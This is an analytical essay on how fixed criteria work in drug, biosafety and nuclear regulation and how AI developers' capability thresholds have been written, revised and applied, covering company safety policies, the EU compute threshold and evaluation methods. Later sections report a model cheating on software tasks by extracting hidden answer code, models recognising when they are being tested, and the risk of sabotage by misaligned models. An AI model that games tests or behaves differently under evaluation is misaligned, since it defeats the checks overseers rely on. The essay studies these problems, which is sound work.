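In a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member criticised the FDA for contradicting its own guidance and noted that advocates and scientists considered the proposed trial unethical, as part of a broader attack on the agency's leadership. There is a reasonable scientific case for a sham operation, because Huntington's disease progresses at different speeds and patients who know they have had brain surgery may feel better for a while. But the FDA should have insisted on one before patients had undergone the operation. The weaknesses of outside comparison groups were well known when uniQure designed its study, unlike the FDA's evidence against triglycerides in the Amarin case.

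Capricor Therapeutics tested a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles and the heart. The final-stage trial met its primary endpoint, improved use of the arms. The FDA had rejected the therapy in July 2025. A year later, the agency asked its outside advisers to vote on a secondary endpoint, the heart's ability to pump blood, and they recommended against approval by nine votes to three, BioSpace reported.

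The primary endpoint determines the trial's result, so the vote does not make the trial a failure. The FDA may ask whether a drug helps the heart if the company wants to sell it for that purpose. But if the agency considered the heart the central question, it had good reason to press for a heart endpoint before the trial began.

Mikhail says he wants an "adapted" system for rare diseases because too much flexibility makes the agency hard to predict. In October 2026 the FDA announced a framework intended to make trial requirements more consistent across its divisions, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. Companies will have to come to early meetings ready to discuss their endpoints, the number of trials, the control group and the analysis plan, as officials explained in BioSpace's *FDA's new rare disease framework aims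 to leverage patient voices*. Such meetings could prevent disputes like Capricor's, but they would not have been enough for uniQure, which received early guidance and then faced new officials who disagreed with that guidance.

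## What thresholds were fixed for AI, and how were they applied?

Three companies wrote the best-known thresholds for dangerous abilities in AI models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each tried to write triggers, promising that if one of its models became able to do a particular dangerous thing, the company would put stronger safeguards in place before going further.

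All three have since rewritten their documents. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, so the wording that applied to a given model depends on when the company assessed it.

### Three frameworks side by side

The thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare because every company has one. This table shows them as they stood in 2025, when models first came close to reaching them.

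| Part | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object judged | A model "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested | New frontier models and major upgrades | Frontier models, at intervals |
| Measure | Open: tests that staff design at the time, plus a written argument | Mostly open: automated tests, then closer study by experts | Mostly open: "early warning" tests |
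| Cut-off | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Judge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Consequence | A defined set of safeguards, or limits on release and training | Safeguards that leadership finds sufficient, before release | A written case for safety before general release, and tighter security |
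| Changing the text | The board, after consulting a trust that helps to choose its members | Leadership, advised by the same group | Google DeepMind, after periodic reviews |

Anthropic was most exact about when to test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model tested, or once six months of other improvements had built up. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. The company also said who would decide and what would follow.

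The measure and the cut-off are much vaguer. No company has said which score on which test would show that a model "significantly" helps a novice, so even someone with all of the model's test scores couldn't tell whether it does.

Companies have partly made up for this with an earlier and simpler warning line. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, and the company added safeguards without finding that the model had passed the real threshold. Similarly, Anthropic considered its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Such a line works well while models are far below it, but the only possible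 results are "safe" and "look more closely".

### What AI Safety Levels took from biosafety

Anthropic borrowed the numbering of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from biosafety levels, along with the idea that greater danger requires stricter containment. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously.

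Biosafety has one scale for microbes and another for laboratories, but Anthropic began with a single scale for models and their safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds to describe models, as risk groups describe microbes, and ASLs to describe only safeguards.

Officials defining BSL-4 could also draw on scientists' experience of containing existing agents such as smallpox, whereas Anthropic was describing safeguards for models that nobody had built. It left the higher levels for later and at first promised to define each one, with its tests, before it built a model at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because, it said, dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For instance, a model might be excellent at biology but mediocre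 at AI research, so no single level would describe it.

Anthropic's numbered levels now mostly label existing safeguards. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it found a list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. NIH has kept its four biosafety levels despite similar doubts about its risk groups, probably because laboratories have already built rooms to those specifications.

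### How the tests dropped out of the policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy resembled a drug trial more than any later version did. It relied on evaluations that the company specified beforehand and its board approved. Testers were to use 1% of the training compute to elicit the model's capabilities. The tests were to leave a safety buffer large enough that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute without reaching the danger level.

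After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without first amending the policy, which was arguably a breach. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to do that with confidence.

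The company judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, and it is probably right. The missed deadline is trivial, and the new autonomy tasks may well have been better, but the weak elicitation is more serious.

In October 2024 Anthropic removed the specified tests, the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer from its policy. Staff would instead have to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are sensible, but the change meant that Anthropic would choose the measure when it already had the model. Naming a primary endpoint in a clinical trial is supposed to prevent this.

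In the same revision, Anthropic changed what happens when a model can copy itself and survive on its own. This ability had originally triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had described, did not justify ASL-3 and should instead prompt further testing. It made this change before announcing that any model had met the threshold.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

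On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic called the step precautionary. It had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help a novice build a weapon, and said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had this ability.

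Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Opus 4's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), participants with the model scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% average of those with only the internet. But the policy did not specify what ratio would count as "significantly".

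However, Anthropic wrote in its policy that if it could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, "we will act as though the model has surpassed" it. This put the burden of proof on the company, which had to apply the safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had reached the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4. So although Anthropic called its decision a precaution, it applied the capability criterion as written.

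The consequence is a different matter. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended what ASL-3 security required. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government. The amendment also excluded other insiders whom a state had compromised, and any employee with access, or the ability to request access, to the systems that handle a model's weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.)

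Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of novices, who are more likely to gain access by tricking the public model than through an employee who steals it. But the company called the change minor, and made it when a decision about Opus 4 must have been close. In the nuclear case of the misplaced wall, the builder could at least calculate whether the buildings would touch, but people outside Anthropic had no comparable way to check how much the insider threat mattered.

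### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models from Low to Critical in four areas, including persuasion. It could release a model only if the rating was Medium or lower after safeguards were applied. In April 2025, the company removed the two lower ratings and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. A model rated High must now have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development.

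Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards anyway.

OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT agent was much like Anthropic's in May, and OpenAI responded in much the same way. But OpenAI had defined High by what a model can do, and it acknowledged that it had no proof that ChatGPT agent met that definition, so it acted as a precaution. This difference probably had little effect on public safety, because both companies put filters in place. It matters more for the next decision, because OpenAI could choose not to take the precaution with another model, whereas Anthropic would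 have had to amend its policy to do that.

### The "zone of ambiguity" and the rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was also having trouble ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that confidently ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

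Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In the announcement, the company said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a laboratory trial with real participants, but such trials take so long that better models are out by the time the results are in.

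The new policy changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under the old version, if Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards, it had to restrict release and stop training more capable models. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer promises to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first list still commits Anthropic to at least its existing ASL-3 protections for known weapons. For more advanced abilities, much of that list consists of public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding" and will grade itself on.

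Anthropic still promises to delay development, but under narrower conditions. It will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes its threshold for automated research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Both conditions depend on facts about other companies, which Anthropic acknowledges it will often not know.

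Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The rewrite also freed the company from a burdensome promise as its models approached the higher levels. Critics have accused it of weakening its commitments under commercial pressure, which could be true even if the stated reason is too.

The policy moved from rules towards principles. A developer should now make "a strong argument" that a given harm is unlikely. Anthropic concedes that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and under some conditions an independent reviewer must comment on it publicly.

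### A release decision outside the thresholds

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This limit on access was stricter than those Anthropic had adopted for Opus 4.

Yet the table in Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 version listed them among abilities to watch, for which the company would set a threshold later. The April 2026 table covers only known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. With no criterion to apply or override, Anthropic used its judgement about the model, and a less cautious developer could have released it without breaking an identically worded policy.

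### The two weapons thresholds

Anthropic now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. CB-1 closely follows the 2025 wording about people with basic technical training, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic has substantially rewritten the second threshold.

| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | How bad the weapon could be |
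|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | "Substantially uplift" their development work | Not stated |
| April 2026 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as Covid |
| May 2026 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading specialists | "Comparable to or worse than" Covid |

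In the latest wording, Anthropic specifies more precisely that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold is now easier to reach in one respect, because a weapon as bad as Covid counts, where previously it had to be far worse. But it is harder to reach in another, since a model now has to replace a rare expert and significant help is no longer enough. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance. That is hard to accept, because a good assistant can help an expert team significantly without being able to replace its leading scientist.

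The revision took effect on 26 May. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a more restricted version of the same model, Claude Fable 5. According to their system card, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it did not cross CB-2. That finding comes close to meeting the April wording's requirement about help. The company could still have argued that the weapons in question would not be far worse than Covid, so the model might not have crossed the threshold under either wording. But the revision came two weeks before the decision and changed the wording on the exact point at issue.

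Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, states that the model meets the lower threshold, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In May 2025 the company had not established this capability but could not rule it out. It judged that the September model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

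The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold in the case of such uncertainty. Under the current policy, the company assesses in its reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, so a model it is unsure about can be treated as below the threshold. Anthropic still kept the previous biological safeguards on the public version, which limits the practical effect of the change.

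Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, can be compared with Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. In an exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on open-ended scientific problems, and graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce each result without it. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2. If that is right, the lower estimate for Opus 5.5 gives no reason to think that it did.

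The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because the wording of CB-2 doesn't connect 15 days, or 30, to replacing a world-leading specialist. Readers can see that each model is better than the last, but they can't tell when one crosses the threshold.

The effect of CB-1 is easier to see. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Biosafety rules similarly let trained staff with the right laboratory handle materials that others may not.

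But the safeguards that the threshold triggered had a large gap. Citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The 2025 policy allowed weaker filters for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance, so switching them off was not automatically a breach. Still, the company downgraded a verdict it had published in February.

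### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI reached its highest cyber rating, Critical, in two steps. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and as a precaution it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, a finding that went against the company's commercial interest.

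OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. "Many" and "well-defended" leave room for argument, but a tester can watch a model do these things. A working break-in is much better evidence than a written plan for a weapon that nobody can safely build. This probably helps explain why OpenAI could reach a definite answer in cybersecurity but had not in biology.

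It is less clear whether OpenAI applied the consequence as written. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company stopped some of its work, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and began to release Astra on 3 September with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group. OpenAI followed its framework if it set the standard first and then met it, but if it decided what would be sufficient while looking at what it had built, it set part of the criterion after seeing the evidence. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, which makes the order of events more important and harder to reconstruct.

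### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, the one for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. According to a footnote, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

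In April 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at double the rate of progress it would expect if AI made no significant contribution. That threshold could be met even if nothing had sped up. If progress without AI's help would have fallen to half its usual speed, and AI's help kept it at the usual speed, the rate would be double what it would have been. In July Anthropic ruled this case out by requiring the rate also to be double the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the new wording, along with that of CB-2, among the policy changes.

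Anthropic's answer under the harder test soon changed from "no" to "yes". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that early in November the company told prospective investors it might soon meet the threshold but that no current model had. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, also said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic amended its prospectus the next day to say that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

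Zinner points out that the first statement concerns one model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading, so they don't contradict each other. The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough. The company therefore applied the threshold as written, although this went against its interest in appearing to have the technology under control. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk it knows about.

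The finding for Mythos 5.2 is more doubtful. thezvi cites an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. He concludes that Anthropic had to treat the model as over the threshold. His argument would be strong under the 2025 rule for doubtful cases, but the current threshold is met only if Anthropic "determine[s]" that a doubling has occurred or is coming. Even with a numerical threshold, an estimate this uncertain does not compel that finding or support much confidence in the opposite one.

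Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its published goals for security and for monitoring its own development, and to get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on such models. The conditional promises about delay also then apply, but meeting the threshold does not by itself stop any training. UA.News reported that the company is considering a further change to the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

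### A threshold anyone can calculate

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. This criterion has all six parts. The object is a general-purpose model, the measure is the total computation used in training, and the cut-off is 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the cut-off or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the cut-off through a set legal procedure.

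Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a model before they start. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data), and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the cut-off. Two people who apply this formula to the same figures will get the same answer, as will two inspectors who check an organism against a list of select agents.

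Most cases need only arithmetic, but some judgement remains. Someone has to decide what counts as training, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines include, for example, computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the cut-off because of its abilities or its number of users.

Training computation is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months after Llama 3.1, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the cut-off and less than a tenth of Llama's total. The law presumed only Llama to be risky, yet DeepSeek reported that its model scored higher than Llama on most of the tests it ran.

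Better algorithms caused part of this gap, and they keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model spend longer on each question, which adds ability without adding much to the training total. As hardware gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold. Few models were above it when lawmakers agreed on the number in 2023, but by June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models than regulators can usefully study and still miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

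The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also has a more modest purpose than the companies' thresholds. It determines which developers must assess their models' risks, much as an agent's name determines which laboratories must register. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer above the threshold must still decide whether its model gives people too much help in making weapons.

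## Is general-purpose AI harder to test against a fixed criterion?

Drafters can write a precise criterion for AI if they settle for counting arithmetic operations, as the EU did. Criteria for what a model can do have been vaguer. Better wording would help, but wording is only part of the difficulty. A fixed test works best when the thing judged has five properties:

- it is the same thing in the test and in use;
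- people can list the harms it might do;
- the measurement has a known link to the harm;
- the evidence arrives before the decision;
- the thing does not react to being tested.

Pathogens, reactors and drugs usually have most of these. General-purpose AI has less of each, though in some cases this is because of choices developers or governments have made.

### Same model, different scores

A drug company tests a molecule at a stated dose and then sells it at that dose. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the law helps by defining what counts as a new drug. Because patients all take the same drug, researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of them. A reactor changes as its parts age, but engineers keep records of the changes. A pathogen can keep the same name even after it mutates or scientists alter it.

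The numbers that make up an AI model also stay the same between tests, but what the model can do depends on the software around it. This software, called a harness or scaffold, passes information to the model, stores the model's notes and gives it tools.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

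The harnesses differ in what the model retains. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The second also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting off, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid. The standard harness lets readers compare different companies' models under the same conditions, while the other harness shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. But the scores are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%.

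OpenAI had investigated the earlier model's low score because it did not fit with the model's success elsewhere. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

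These games do not test for anything dangerous, and OpenAI wanted a higher score. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a low score suits the developer, who then has less reason to look for a fault in the harness.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The 59-run method from nuclear licensing doesn't solve this. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 59 runs, testers can be fairly confident that it would succeed in under 5% of further attempts with the same set-up, but they learn little about how it would do with a better one.

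For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept a lower standard of proof. Testers need only be better than the likely attackers at bringing out a model's abilities, and they may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights.

Measurements of how safely a model behaves also vary with the set-up. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored tests on six leading models, following a plan he had registered beforehand. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a follow-up experiment, turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed scores on most tests by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole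 procedure and not a change in the models.

Two of Gringras's three scaffolds made little difference on average. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points, apparently because most of the copies never saw the answer options. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration, and that a single overall safety score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

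He did not test for catastrophic abilities, and one of the six models helped build his test software, so another team should repeat the work. But a regulator could respond to his results by approving a model together with its harness, as the FDA approves a drug at a particular dose. That would suit a finished product such as ChatGPT better than a model that thousands of outside programmers connect to their own tools.

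### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Testers also have to decide how to score what they see. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

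Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
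| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards at 40 hours. Sol would be below the threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two. As with the rescue medicine in the diabetes trial, each figure measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules. Criminals don't follow rules, which is a reason to use the highest figure when testing for dangerous abilities. That figure may still overstate them, because Sol was exploiting flaws in the test, and a real target won't usually have the answer in a hidden file.

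METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so nobody could accuse METR of picking the 11.3-hour figure because it liked the result. Yet METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Fixing a rule in advance prevents evaluators from choosing the analysis that suits them, but the result may still be too uncertain to use.

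A shortage of hard tasks also limits the test. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR also revises the tasks. In January, METR (2026) announced that it had added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. These changes probably improved the test, but a 40-hour threshold would not mean quite the same thing before and after them.

Many AI tests leave similar choices open. When a model refuses a request, the tester can count the refusal as a failure, leave it out or ask again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can easily choose the option that suits them once they have seen the results.

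### Harms that nobody has listed

Drug regulators know where to look for most side effects. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. The main harm from a reactor is a release of radiation. Engineers may overlook a way this could happen or, as at Fukushima, underestimate one, but they know what they are trying to prevent. A pathogen causes disease, though it may do so in a species nobody expected.

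Carpenter and Ezell think AI is difficult to test because people can name some harms without being able to estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. They compare "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial institutions faced before the 2008 crisis, when testers had not imagined a large enough fall in house prices. Barnett and Thiergart add that a language model trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that humans had missed.

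Some criteria are useful even when the list of dangers is incomplete. A developer can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without knowing what else might go wrong, but passing that test shows nothing about the other dangers. Drugs also cause side effects that appear only after approval. But a drug company tests its product on the kind of patient who will take it and for the purpose on the label, whereas a general-purpose model has uses that its developer did not plan.

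### Cladding temperature and biology quizzes

The 2,200°F limit on fuel cladding is a proxy, but engineers understand how it relates to the harm. Researchers can heat a piece of the alloy in a laboratory and see when it becomes brittle enough to shatter. They did more experiments of this kind and found that the limit had missed some ways cladding can become brittle.

A model that answers 80% of the questions in a virology quiz can lead to an attack only if somebody wants to carry one out, asks the right questions, obtains the materials and succeeds at laboratory work, which the quiz does not test. Nobody knows how much the risk rises if the score goes from 80% to 90%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's score on a set of questions predicts well how it will do on similar questions, but that real tasks do not come from a question set. This is why Anthropic still did not know whether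 its models were dangerous after they had passed most of the quick biology tests.

Testers can even be wrong about what a test measures. Gringras registered a set of questions he thought tested sycophancy, then realised they tested factual recall. He added a replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. Registration made the mistake easy to see but could not have prevented it.

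Drugs fall between these cases. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which can mislead. Researchers can later check a surrogate by counting the patients who fall ill or die, but nobody can wait for attacks to find out whether a biology quiz measures how dangerous an AI model is.

AI testers can get closer to the nuclear approach by having people attempt individual steps of the laboratory work with harmless materials. Cybersecurity is even easier to test, because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real system. The weak link between test results and harm is therefore a bigger problem for some dangerous abilities than for others.

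### Decisions that cannot wait for the evidence

Drug trials and reactor projects take years. Biogen began its aducanumab trials in 2015 and stopped them in 2019. Vogtle Unit 3 entered service more than 11 years after the NRC licensed it. The NRC's faster new rules still allow up to 18 months for a review.

Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a 24-week trial of Mythos 5, the length of treatment in PROSERA, had begun on the day of its release with every participant already signed up, it would have ended on 24 November, after both newer versions were out.

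Drug companies would like to sell their products sooner, but the law makes them wait. A government could slow AI releases in the same way, although developers in other countries might carry on.

Harm that may occur before release is harder to deal with. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas a thief could copy and use an unreleased model. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned model could also do serious damage while its developer is training it or using it internally. The decision may therefore have to come before the model exists, when the only evidence is from earlier models.

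Anthropic tried to get such early evidence with its original sixfold buffer. This relied on finding a milder ability that appears long enough before the dangerous one for testers to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the gap could be too short, or that one improvement in training could produce both abilities at once. Biosafety officials face a similar problem with an altered virus, since they must decide about the experiment before the virus exists.

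Drug regulators do not always get their evidence in time either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### Models that recognise a test

A virus behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but people behave better when they are watched, which is why drug trials conceal who has received the placebo. Volkswagen engineers programmed the company's diesel cars to emit less pollution during emissions tests.

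AI models can often tell when they are in a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from ordinary use. A model's score is roughly how often it would rate a test transcript as more test-like than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

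Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about being tested unprompted or acts on it. How often models mention being tested without being asked seems to depend on the model and the task. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more than earlier models. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of its 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

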